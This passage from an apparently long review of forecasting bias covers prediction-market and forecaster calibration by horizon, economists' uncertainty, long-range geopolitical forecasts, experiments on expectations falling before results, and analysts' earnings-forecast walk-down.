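| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 64% | 17% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 53% | 8% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 54% | 9% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 49% | 6% |

The Brier score here is better at long range, even though forecasts on a given question generally improve as its end approaches. This is mainly because forecasts on the long-range questions were more extreme, and mostly low. Perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same spread would have scored 0.138 under a year and 0.118 beyond five years. The actual scores were worse by 0.024 and 0.022, so miscalibration worsened the score by about the same amount at both distances.

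The corrected percentages are rough. On the other half of the data, the correction worked well only for forecasts of less than a year, so the long-range figures indicate the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

Long-range forecasts of 20% are too high on both PredictionBook and Kalshi, but at 70% the two are biased in opposite directions. A 70% Kalshi price more than a month before settlement is too low on average, while a 70% PredictionBook forecast made more than a year ahead was much too high. The market prices are therefore too close to 50%, whereas the PredictionBook forecasts lean towards "yes". This suggests that ignorance of the distant future doesn't automatically push people towards 50%. Something about markets probably keeps the prices of favourites too low, but it could as easily be disagreement between traders with fixed budgets as the cost of waiting for settlement.

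Some of the bias may come from sorting the forecasts by when each question actually ended, which puts too many "no" outcomes among the long-range forecasts. But that sorting should also make short-range forecasts look too low, and on PredictionBook they were slightly too high.

Hoga and Lehmann suspected that forecasters on Metaculus wanted to earn points early. That motive should be weak on PredictionBook, which has no rankings or prizes, so if the lean there is real, it looks more like honest error. Most questions ask whether a particular thing will happen, and people may be reluctant to give only a 5% chance to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen.

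A market price combines many people's views, so it is more comparable with Metaculus's crowd forecast than with an individual's forecast. The crowd forecast is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. For 798 questions resolved by 2021, it was well calibrated less than a year before resolution. Further out, events happened less often than the crowd predicted, as on PredictionBook. The crowd also scored as underconfident at every horizon, largely because most of its forecasts were below 50% and events happened even less often than it expected.

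That score is flawed because it averaged each question's forecasts over all the time the question spent in a horizon group. Suppose the crowd gives 100 questions a 50% chance for six months. Decisive news then arrives on all of them, and for the next six months the crowd gives half of them 100% and the other half 0%. The crowd is perfectly calibrated every day, but its average forecast over the year is 75% for the events that happened and 25% for those that didn't, which looks like extreme compression. Using each question's forecast at one moment avoids this.

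Metaculus's crowd forecasts look somewhat underconfident even at the midpoint of each question's life, so a crowd can be underconfident with no money at stake. One well-known reason is that the median does not combine different people's evidence. If several people each have a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, their combined evidence may justify 85%, but the median remains at 70%. Part of the compression in market prices could arise in the same way, and paying interest would not remove that part.

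### Three snapshots on Manifold

Manifold is an intermediate case. Its users bet a virtual currency called mana. They cannot use mana elsewhere while it is in a bet, but they lose no real interest by waiting. Mana is a weak incentive for some users. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay by a daily user, treats the site mainly as an odd kind of social media.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) took the probabilities of resolved yes-or-no markets three days after each opened, halfway through its life, and three days before its end. About 36% of the markets resolved "yes". The probabilities were on average about eight percentage points too high in the first snapshot, six in the second and one in the third. The same markets appear in all three snapshots, so a changing mix of questions cannot have produced this decline.

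In the first snapshot, events happened less often than predicted at every probability level, including among favourites. The locked-capital model instead implies that favourites' prices should be too low. Either the cost of tying up mana is too small to matter, or another bias outweighs its effect.

The eight-point figure is probably too high. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week, and markets that end within days usually do so because the event happened. Suppose traders correctly give 100 events a 40% chance each, and ten of them happen in the first week. The filter removes those ten. Of the remaining 90 events, 30 happen, or 33%, so the correct forecasts look seven points too high. A reader pointed out that the filters relied on information nobody had at the time of the forecast. The author agreed and tried to use scheduled closing dates instead, but Manifold overwrites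 these when a market resolves early. The author then decided to withdraw the post.

Markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024 also supplied many poor early forecasts. The sample includes 6,082 of these markets, of which 16.3% resolved "yes". Three days after opening, their Brier score was 28% worse than if traders had given every resolution a 16.3% chance. It was the same as if they had given every resolution a 36% chance, which is about the rate at which Manifold markets in general resolve "yes". Three days before the end, the markets' error was about a quarter of what the constant 16.3% forecast would have produced.

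The same measure, the share by which traders reduced the error of a constant base-rate forecast, gives some idea of how quickly useful information arrives in other subjects:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved "yes" | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 25% | 38% | 67% |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 16% | 30% | 63% |
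| Wars | 1,191 | 21% | 9% | 34% | 70% |
| American football (NFL) | 1,417 | 47% | 11% | 18% | 34% |

Three days before a question closes, traders know much more about the outcome of a war than about a football result. In markets that lasted about a year, the first prices predicted outcomes hardly better than the base rate did. The base rate is a demanding benchmark because nobody knew it in advance, but the result means that readers may learn little from a new long-range market beyond how often such events happen.

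### Economists' stated uncertainty

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists every quarter for their best forecasts of annual output growth and inflation. It also asks them to divide 100% among ranges of possible values, and the width of the resulting histogram shows how uncertain they think they are.

*Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compared this stated uncertainty with the same economists' later errors in forecasting growth and inflation for each year from 1983 to 2010. The forecasts ran from eight quarters ahead (made in the first quarter of the previous year) to one quarter ahead (made in the last quarter of the year itself). The figures are in percentage points. "Stated" is the average standard deviation of the histograms, and "actual" is the root mean square of individual forecasters' errors.

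| Quarters ahead | Growth, stated | Growth, actual | Inflation, stated | Inflation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.62 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The economists were overconfident about next year's growth, but late in the year they were underconfident about the current year's growth and inflation. Their errors shrank by more than three-quarters as the end of the year approached, while their stated uncertainty only halved. The published version, *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post* (Clements, 2014), reaches the same conclusion.

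A large part of the fall in actual error is simple arithmetic. Annual growth compares the whole of one year with the whole of the year before. Output gained in the first quarter raises all four quarters of the year, while output gained in the last quarter raises only one. The weights on quarterly growth are therefore 1 for the first quarter, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Growth late in the previous year matters too, with weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 going backwards. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the remaining uncertainty is

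σ(h) = σ(q) × √(sum of the squared weights of the h quarters still unknown)

where σ(q) is the standard deviation of growth in one quarter. With all seven weighted quarters unknown, the square root is 1.66. With only the last one unknown, it is 0.25, so uncertainty should fall to 15% of its starting level. The economists' stated uncertainty fell only to 46% for growth and 57% for inflation. Clements suggests that they may not realise how much of the annual figure is already settled by autumn. Statistical models do better. Clements and Galvão (2014), in *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, found that model estimates of uncertainty at each horizon were closer to the realised errors than the survey respondents' own estimates.

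The finding that economists are underconfident shortly before the outcome depends on where their intervals are centred. Clements took the width of each interval from the economist's histogram and centred it on their separate best forecast. One quarter ahead, intervals that should have contained inflation 50% of the time contained it 90% of the time. When he centred them on the histogram's average instead, they contained it 53% of the time, and intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so 86% of the time. The histograms were therefore about wide enough to allow for the error in their own averages. The separate best forecasts were more accurate, perhaps because the economists updated them each quarter and took less care over the histograms.

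The method also sets a minimum on the measured width. When an economist put all the probability into one or two ranges, Clements had to assume a triangular distribution over them. For a single range one percentage point wide, a symmetrical triangle has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, almost as large as the actual inflation error in the last quarter. The average stated figure is 0.48, so this minimum can explain only part of the excess.

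The evidence that forecasters are overconfident about next year's growth depends heavily on one recession. Each horizon has between 600 and 800 individual intervals, but they all concern the same 28 years. Across all surveys, errors in the consensus forecast of growth eight quarters ahead had a standard deviation of 1.60 points, compared with stated uncertainty of about 1.0. Excluding the surveys from 2007 onwards lowers the standard deviation to 1.21 and leaves stated uncertainty about the same, so most of the gap disappears. An economist working in 2006 could reasonably have concluded that forecasters were only slightly overconfident.

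Clements ranked 23 economists by their stated uncertainty and by their actual errors at each horizon, and found that the more confident ones were not reliably more accurate. For inflation at longer horizons, there were even signs that they were less accurate.

The survey bears on the locked-capital question because its respondents are a second group with no money at stake whose distant forecasts are not too cautious. The comparison is loose, because a histogram can be too narrow without making every yes-or-no probability too extreme. An economist with a narrow histogram centred on 2% growth will be overconfident about whether growth exceeds 4%, but may say 50% when asked whether it exceeds 2%.

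### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Records of longer forecasts are scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that historical long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Others are precise but hard to check, for example because a government agency no longer measures the variable reliably.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied an unusual set of precise long-range forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a slightly different list and also made forecasts about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues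 chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting accurately.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three horizons, and the others had 0.057. Compared with always forecasting the base rate, the specialists cut the error by more than half and the others by about a quarter. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against the others' 0.092. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though the specialists did so less. They also underestimated border changes, but this underestimate was statistically clear only at five years.

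The answer scale may have contributed to that last result. It ran in steps of 10%, so people had to round any risk below 5% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of answers. Someone who saw a 4% risk of secession in the next five years would have answered 0%, and such small risks are most common at the shortest horizon.

Questions of the form "by such a date" also require forecasters to add up risk over time. If the chance is p in each period and the periods are independent, the chance over T periods is

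1 − (1 − p)^T

A 10% risk over five years, if it stays constant, becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Earlier experiments found that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. A forecaster who is right about the first five years but barely raises the figure afterwards will be too low at 25 years, even if their knowledge and motives stay the same. This error can also offset an initial overestimate. Someone who starts too high, at 50%, and then moves only to 60% may end up closer to the truth than someone who starts at 50% and compounds the risk correctly.

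Forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons in both subjects, with the Brier score rising by about 0.002 per year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. This is partly because more events have had time to happen after 25 years, which makes the outcomes less one-sided. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved "yes" after five years, compared with five after 25. Someone who knew these rates and gave them as the forecast for every question would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. That is a steeper rise than the forecasters' own, so their accuracy on nuclear weapons did not worsen relative to this benchmark as the horizon lengthened.

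The five "yes" answers represent only three events: the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both surveys asked about them. The nine border changes are also related, with three involving Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much a different history would have changed the results. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

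### Whether early accuracy predicts later accuracy

Anyone deciding today whose 25-year forecasts to trust can only check how the same people's shorter-range forecasts turned out. Tetlock and colleagues offer some support for doing so. Accuracy declined more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists already had an advantage at shorter range, than on borders, where they had none. But this compares two subjects that differ in many other ways, and it provides little evidence about whether the individuals who did best in the first five years also did best later.

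Even that comparison is difficult because the forecast periods overlap. A country that declares itself a nuclear power within five years has also done so within 25, so the instructions correctly required people never to lower a probability as the period grew longer. Someone who gave Pakistan an 80% chance by 2002 had to give it at least 80% by 2022, and received credit for the same insight at all three horizons. Early and late scores would therefore be correlated even if nobody could foresee anything beyond the fifth year.

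A cleaner test would score the later years separately, using only the countries that had not yet changed. For the 1997 forecasts, the only change left to score between the fifth and tenth years is North Korea's, and there are none between the tenth and 25th. So the longest of these forecasts tested only whether people avoided predicting further nuclear powers. The 1988 forecasts add one late event, also North Korea's change, judged by 13 people.

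PredictionBook has far more questions, but over shorter periods. People who made a single forecast there had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than answering 50% to everything, while those with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. Frequent forecasters' advantage did not seem to depend on how far ahead they were forecasting. It isn't clear that practice caused this advantage. Their last 50 forecasts scored no better than their first 50, although the later questions may have been harder. People who forecast well may also be more likely to continue.

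In forecasts more than a year ahead, every group of PredictionBook users, including the most experienced, still overestimated the probability of events it considered likely. Forecasters with good short-range records may therefore make smaller errors at long range but still share this bias. Averaging their forecasts would not remove it, because averaging cancels only errors in opposite directions.

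Long-range forecasts take years to produce data, and those data may provide less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Someone who wrote down 300 ten-year forecasts today would have to wait until 2036 to learn from their final outcomes. By then, a single pandemic or war could have decided dozens of them at once, as Covid-19 did for many forecasts made in 2015.

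## Experiments on people who await a result or expect to be checked

The forecasters in the last section mostly predicted events that had little to do with them personally. When people predict their own results, their estimates tend to fall as the news approaches, and sometimes end up too low. Psychologists have tried to find out why by varying when people expect their results. Other experimenters have told people in advance that someone will judge their forecasts.

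### Estimates that fall during the wait

*Forsaking Optimism*, a review by Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd (2006), describes a 1996 study by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez in which students estimated their score on a class exam four times. About a month before the exam, the students expected higher scores than they went on to get. Their estimates became realistic after the exam and were still fairly realistic when the professor arrived with the grades. In the last few moments, as the professor called out names and handed back the papers, their estimates became less accurate, falling below their actual scores, even though they knew far more than they had a month earlier.

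Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec (1993), in *The effect of temporal perspective on subjective confidence*, found a related decline in people's confidence that they will do well on a task as it approaches. Part of that decline is reasonable. A month before an exam, a student can still plan to study, and by the morning of the exam the plan has worked or failed. Once the exam is over, the student can no longer change the grade, so a further decline needs another explanation.

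Sweeny and Krizan pooled 71 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis, comparing people's expectations long before feedback with their expectations shortly before it. Expectations fell overall as feedback approached. Wilson and Sweeny (2024) note in *Volatility in Expectations While Awaiting Important News* that they fell even in studies where people could no longer affect the result.

Researchers often can't tell whether a lower estimate is better, because they don't know what the person should have expected. Taylor and Shepperd avoided this problem in an experiment that Carroll and colleagues also describe. They told students about an invented medical condition and said that 20% of students test positive for it. Students who expected to take the test put their own chance above 20% on average, and raised it as time passed. Those who did not expect a test kept the same estimate throughout. Both groups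 had the same information, so the average estimate should have stayed at 20%.

The changes are usually small. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* (Villano, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) followed 625 chemistry students through a semester with four or five exams. The students stated the grade they expected within half an hour of finishing each exam, and again two to four days later, just before they saw the result. Over 2,695 pairs of estimates, the expected grade fell by an average of 2.74 points out of 100. It stayed the same in 45% of cases, fell in 43% and rose in 12%. The best predictor of a fall was a recent disappointment. Students whose previous grade was ten points below what they expected lowered their next estimate by about 1.2 points more than students whose previous grade matched their expectation.

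Villano and colleagues doubt that students' estimates fell because they learned more about their grades, for example by comparing answers with classmates, since new information should move estimates up as well as down. That argument works only if the first estimates were right on average. If students leave the exam too optimistic, accurate information will correct most of their estimates downward.

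Pessimism can also last for months. Wilson and Sweeny recruited 248 law graduates who were about to take California's bar exam in 2013. Every two weeks during the four-month wait for results, the graduates estimated the probability that they had passed. The average estimate was 67%. Of the 216 who later reported a result, 183 had passed, or 85%. Even if the other 32 all failed, 74% of the full group passed, so the graduates were too pessimistic on average. Their pessimism was partly understandable, since only 56% of everyone who took the exam passed and they could not have known that their group would do so much better.

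Expectations sometimes fall simply because people follow the news. *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* surveyed Californians at five points before and after the state voted down a 2010 measure to legalise cannabis. Well-informed voters became less confident that the measure would pass as the vote approached, in line with the polls. Being well informed made less difference among supporters than among opponents, so hope seems to have slowed the correction. Supporters who stayed optimistic were more likely to vote and were more disappointed afterwards.

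### No decline over twelve seconds

In *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations within a controlled cognitive task*, Bennett (2022) looked for the same effect over a much shorter wait. In the first of two experiments, 60 people played a series of gambles with ten red and blue cards, some of them face down. After twelve seconds the computer picked a card, and players won points worth about three cents if it was the winning colour. They stated their chance of winning at some point during each wait.

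Their answers stayed about the same. For gambles with only one hidden card, the 95% interval excludes a change of more than about 3.5 percentage points over the whole wait.

The players might have been working out the correct probability instead of reporting what they felt, so the second experiment offered 60 other people a fixed number of points to leave each gamble early. Anyone whose hopes were fading should have become more willing to accept. People accepted 54% of the offers that were half a point below the gamble's average value and 16% of those 2.5 points below it, so they paid attention to the size of the offer. But they were no more likely to accept just before the card appeared than at the start. In both experiments the data clearly favoured a model with no effect of time over one that included it, with probabilities of 94% and 99% for the model without the effect.

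Bennett does not take this as evidence against the exam studies. The wait may have been too short, as Sweeny and Krizan's meta-analysis found larger declines over longer waits. Or people may not brace for the turn of a card because it reflects nothing about them. The tiny stakes are a less convincing reason, because the meta-analysis also found larger declines when less was at stake. The medical experiment found the opposite effect of stakes, with a shift only when students believed the condition was severe. The shortest wait over which anyone has found a decline is about 20 minutes, so it isn't known what happens between twelve seconds and 20 minutes.

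The result shows that expectations do not fall just because an outcome is close. Someone watching a prediction market in its last minute is arguably more like Bennett's card players than like a student awaiting a grade, so the exam studies are a poor guide to market prices near settlement.

### Why estimates fall

One explanation is *bracing*, in which people lower their expectations in advance because bad news hurts more when it comes as a surprise. Shepperd recommended the habit in 1996, in University of Florida News' *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst*, saying it is best to predict that you won't get the promotion. Villano and colleagues found that bracing helps, but only briefly. In the first hour, students who had lowered their estimates felt less bad if their grade was up to about 11 points below what they had first expected, but not if it was further below.

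A second explanation is that people think about distant events in terms of what they want and about near ones in terms of what is feasible. A third is accountability, since an optimistic forecast can make someone look boastful or foolish once the result is known. People may also learn more as time passes. University seniors in the 1996 research lowered their starting salary estimates shortly before graduation, and the new estimates were more accurate. Sophomores and juniors, who were not yet looking for jobs, did not change theirs.

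To separate these explanations, researchers need to vary when people get the news and keep everything else the same. Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005) did this in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*. They gave 108 students a cup of decaffeinated coffee and then a 40-question verbal test, and said the scores would arrive by post in three days. After the test, some randomly chosen students learned that they would get their scores before leaving. The researchers also told half the students that the coffee had been strong and might make them jittery, and the other half that it was decaffeinated. All the students then predicted their scores, which averaged about 25. The table gives the average prediction minus the average actual score.

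| | Score in three days | Score within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Told the coffee was decaffeinated | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Told the coffee was strong | +2.5 | +2.4 |

New information cannot explain the difference in the first row, because the students who would get an early score were chosen at random. Concrete thinking does not explain the second row well. Students in both groups on the right had an envelope in front of them that supposedly held their score, so the news was equally near and real for both. Yet only those who had no other explanation for their nervousness became cautious. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that people treat anxiety as a sign that they have done badly.

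The experiment had only about 25 students in each group. Expecting an early score lowered predictions by 3.5 points in the first row and 0.1 in the second. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference between those effects is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. *What, Me Worry?* (Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues, 1998) provides some support. In two experiments, people who could blame their nerves on "subliminal noise" were more confident about a coming task than those who could not.

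Bracing could still help explain the lower estimates, because fear of disappointment may make people nervous. When Shepperd and colleagues asked students why they had lowered an estimate just before getting an exam back, 37% of the 96 who gave a usable reason said they wanted to avoid disappointment. Another 26% mentioned nerves or insecurity, and 11% mentioned new information. These answers may not be accurate, though, because people sometimes misjudge their own motives.

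Some separate evidence supports the role of concrete thinking. *My fair future self* reports three studies in which people made more positive and more confident predictions about themselves in the distant future than in the near future, though bracing would produce the same difference. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence*. Students who had to imagine better alternatives to reality a month before an exam were no more confident at that point than other students were on exam day. People's thoughts therefore seem to matter more than the date, and a near date may lower confidence by changing those thoughts.

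Researchers can also compare the bracing and concrete-thinking explanations by asking people about someone else's result. A friend's exam grade is just as concrete as one's own, but a bad one is less disappointing. In preliminary work by Carroll and colleagues, people stayed optimistic about a close friend's result even when it was about to arrive. This fits bracing better, although people may also feel obliged to sound hopeful about their friends.

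The coffee experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fear of looking foolish is the main cause of the caution. The experimenter told the students about to get their scores that, for privacy reasons, nobody running the session could see those scores. Those who had no coffee to blame still became cautious. They may have assumed that the researchers would compare predictions with scores later, so this is only a partial test.

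Carroll and colleagues think people usually believe their lower estimates. Someone who expects a score between 70 and 83 might say 78 on one day and 73 on another without being dishonest. But a person who says a low number to avoid "jinxing" the result while privately expecting better is distorting the estimate, in the sense used here. Researchers could tell the two apart with offers like Bennett's. A student who predicts 70 but refuses to sell a bet on scoring 80 when given a low offer doesn't really expect 70.

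### Expecting to be judged

In accountability experiments, researchers tell some people that they will have to justify their judgments to someone else, and compare them with people who don't expect to. Carroll and colleagues draw on Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of this work to argue that people who expect a challenge think more carefully and consider both sides. Such people can also become too negative when they criticise their own view in advance for an audience they don't know.

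Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people become more self-critical mainly when they hear about a check before making up their minds and do not know what the audience thinks. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Announcing a check after someone has published a figure could therefore make that person defend it harder.

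Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to one of four groups (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). One group answered for its accuracy (outcome accountability), another for the quality of its reasoning (process accountability), a third for both, and a control group for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and that advantage grew over time, but forecasters under process accountability shared knowledge more usefully with others.

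This is good evidence that expecting to be checked can reduce honest error. It is weaker evidence about deliberate distortion, because people in a forecasting tournament generally gain nothing by persuading others that an event is likely. The growing advantage also suggests that the forecasters were learning over the ten months, not just being more careful because someone was watching.

People do not always learn much from repeated checks. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and received accurate feedback afterwards. They remembered their past results without bias and knew how good they were compared with other players, but they kept predicting better results than they got. The players faced no penalty for inflated predictions.

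In the coffee experiment, expecting a check within minutes removed the average overestimate, but expecting one in three days did not. Of the 25 students who knew their coffee was decaffeinated and were waiting for the post, 20 predicted too high a score. If anxiety causes the change, a check needs to feel close when the person states the figure, and an audit next quarter may be too distant to have that effect.

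Organisations may not respond in the same way. Students in these experiments had no product to sell, whereas a company that reports a low failure rate can win customers before anyone checks it. Its managers may also worry more about a fine than about disappointment. The company may be able to choose which tests to run and which results to publish, while a student who has handed in an exam can no longer affect the result. Many people usually work on a figure before it is published. The employee who calculates it may feel more like someone predicting a friend's grade than someone awaiting their own, but none of these experiments tested that.

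Analysts' forecasts of company earnings also tend to fall before the announcement, a pattern accountants call the walk-down. But analysts and the managers they talk to have financial reasons to prefer a forecast the company can beat, so a similar decline over time doesn't prove a similar cause.

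## Analysts, company managers and governments forecasting under pressure

Stock analysts usually forecast a single number, such as earnings of $1.10 per share, and finance ministries do the same for growth and the budget deficit. These point forecasts come without probabilities, so they have no calibration slope. Researchers can instead measure directional bias by averaging the forecast minus the outcome over many companies or years, then tracking how that average changes from long horizons to short ones. A positive average means the forecasts were too high.

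These forecasters have a stake in the numbers they forecast. An analyst's employer may want business from the company, a manager may want to sell shares, and a government may want to spend. They also know roughly when the official figure will come out and that others will compare it with the forecast. Their records therefore give some idea of how people with a stake in a figure behave as the check on it approaches.

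### The walk-down

Suppose a company will report earnings of $1.00 per share for the year. Twelve months before the announcement, analysts expect $1.10. They cut their forecasts to $1.06 in the summer, $1.02 in the autumn and $0.99 a few weeks before the announcement. The company then "beats expectations" by a cent, although it earned ten cents less than analysts first predicted.

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for this pattern in American forecasts from 1984 to 2001. For each company, they took the median forecast in each 30-day block before the annual announcement and each two-week block before the quarterly ones. They divided each error by the share price to make companies comparable.

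In each of the five periods studied, the median forecast started too high and fell as the annual announcement approached. Up to 1991, it never fell below the actual figure. In 1992–94 it did so about two months before the announcement, and from 1995 about three months before. The drop below the actual figure also appears among only those companies that existed throughout, so it doesn't come from new kinds of company joining the stock market.

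The median final underestimate after 1992 was only one cent per share, but a cent can still matter to a manager. Earlier research that Richardson and colleagues draw on found that a share price falls more when a company misses the forecast than it rises when the company beats it by the same amount. Other studies found that investors reward a company for beating the latest forecast even if analysts had recently lowered it.

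Managers can influence analysts' forecasts by deciding what information to release and when. Analysts depend on them for that information, and the banks that employ analysts may hope to handle the company's next share issue. According to Richardson and colleagues, managers use this influence to lower forecasts to a level the company can beat, especially when they or the company are about to sell shares.

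Several changes around 1990 made the days after an announcement more important to managers. Stock options became a much larger part of their pay. Companies increasingly banned insiders from trading in the weeks before an announcement, and 80% had such bans by 1997. In May 1991, regulators effectively removed a rule that had made insiders wait six months between exercising an option and selling the shares.

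If this explanation is right, low final forecasts should be more common when insiders sell shares soon afterwards. Richardson and colleagues checked trades by directors and officers in the 20 trading days after each of 53,653 quarterly announcements:

| | Insiders were net sellers | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat the last forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Company met or beat the last forecast, counting only quarters in which the first forecast was too high | 27% | 21% |

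Both rows include companies that hit the forecast exactly, although Richardson and colleagues call all these forecasts "pessimistic". The first gap is not mainly due to sellers working at larger or more profitable companies. The odds of meeting or beating a forecast were still about 40% higher when insiders went on to sell, after adjusting for company size, growth, profitability, research spending and several other characteristics.

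A simpler explanation is that insiders sell after any pleasant surprise because the share price has gone up. Richardson and colleagues included the second row partly to rule this out, but it doesn't fully do so. Every quarter in that row began with a forecast that was too high, and the row counts those that ended without a disappointment. Insiders who merely react to good news would therefore produce a gap there too. Sales that insiders had committed to months in advance would be a cleaner test.

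Insider selling also did not become more common as final forecasts turned too low. Insiders were net sellers in 67% of quarters in 1984–88 and 61% in 1998–2001. The average value of the shares they sold did rise, from $0.46 million to $1.76 million, partly because share prices rose.

Even with these doubts about motive, the walk-down shows that a well-publicised check can remove optimism and still leave some bias. The early optimism had gone by the last month, but from 1992 the final forecasts were slightly too low, at a time when companies had more to gain from meeting or beating them. People who are penalised only for missing on one side have a reason to leave a margin on the other. The margin here was only a cent, so investors who relied on the final forecast were still much better informed than those who relied on the first.

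### Insurance against the costlier mistake

Forecasts could also become less biased near the announcement because analysts simply know more by then. Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, built a model in which knowledge and incentives work together. An analyst pays a price for any error, but a forecast that turns out too low costs more than one that is equally far too high, perhaps because it annoys the company's executives. Writing e for the outcome minus the forecast, the cost is

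L(e) = (exp(ψe) − ψe − 1) / ψ

where ψ is positive and grows with the asymmetry. If the analyst thinks earnings will be μ on average, with a normal distribution and variance σ², the forecast that minimises the expected cost is

f = μ + ψσ²/2

The second term is the bias. The analyst adds a margin to make the worse kind of mistake less likely, and adds a larger one when less is known. With ψ = 1, the margin is 1/8 if σ is 0.5 and 1/2 if σ is 1. If news about earnings arrives at a steady rate, the variance, and therefore the bias, is proportional to the time left. Such an analyst forecasts too high a year ahead and hardly at all too high a week ahead, even though they have not become more honest or learned anything about their own bias.

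For companies in the Dow Jones index, Aiolfi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of forecast errors fell from 12 cents per share for forecasts made a year ahead to under three cents for those made a month ahead. If news arrived steadily, it would fall to about three and a half cents, so the assumption of steady news is roughly right. Because the bias depends on the variance (the standard deviation squared), it should shrink by a factor of at least 16 over those 11 months. A bias of eight cents, for example, would fall to half a cent or less.

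Aiolfi and colleagues argue that a steady decline in bias distinguishes this rational caution from plain irrationality, which would have no reason to vary with the horizon. That seems too strong, because sincere optimism can also produce a bias that shrinks steadily during the year. Annual earnings are the sum of four quarters, and the company reports the first three during the year. If an analyst sincerely overestimates every future quarter by 10%, and the quarters are of equal size, the annual forecast starts 10% too high. It is 7.5% too high after the first quarterly report, 5% after the second and 2.5% after the third.

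In the model, however, neither kind of optimist would end up forecasting too low, because a positive ψ makes the bias shrink towards zero but never cross it. Yet Aiolfi and colleagues report that forecasts for the Dow companies went from too high at 12 months to accurate or slightly too low at the shortest horizons. To produce this pattern in the model, ψ would have to turn negative near the announcement, so that a forecast slightly too high becomes a worse mistake than one slightly too low. One would expect this if managers prefer high forecasts early in the year and ones they can beat at the end. People awaiting exam results also end up predicting too low, but bracing for bad news wouldn't explain why analysts began to do so only in the 1990s.

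Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, note that scholars have explained optimistic forecasts as a way for analysts to win access to managers when earnings are hard to predict. This explanation requires managers to like optimism, but the walk-down suggests that they prefer pessimism at short horizons. Both can be true if access depends on early forecasts and earnings surprises depend on late ones. In that case, studies that report optimism "on average" need to specify the forecast horizon.

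### Optimism returns after each announcement

American companies announce earnings every three months, so analysts get frequent and precise feedback, but they still seem to be too optimistic. In *The Earnings Announcement Return Cycle*, Linnainmaa and Zhang (2018) studied American stocks covered by at least five analysts between 1985 and 2016. Most forecast revisions around an announcement were upward, but the upward share then fell to a low of 37% eight weeks later. Between two and ten weeks after an announcement, analysts of the average company made 3.6 downward revisions and 2.5 upward ones, which suggests that forecasts at the start of that period were too high.

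This cycle arises partly because analysts turn to the next quarter once a company has announced its earnings for the last one. They know less about the next quarter, so by the insurance argument their bias should rise again. Consistent with this, the cycle was stronger for companies whose earnings were more uncertain. Quarterly checks therefore reduced optimism in the forecast about to come due, but optimism returned in forecasts for the following quarter.

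Investors seem to share some of the optimism. These stocks beat the market by about 0.03% a day from the second week after an announcement to the end of the first month, then lagged it by 0.02–0.03% a day in the last month before the next announcement. Linnainmaa and Zhang found that the low returns before announcements disappeared once they removed the days around analysts' revisions. Those days accounted for only 4–14% of the high returns after announcements, so something other than analysts must push prices up then. This doesn't show that revisions cause the price falls, since both could be reactions to the same news.

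### Do individual analysts do it?

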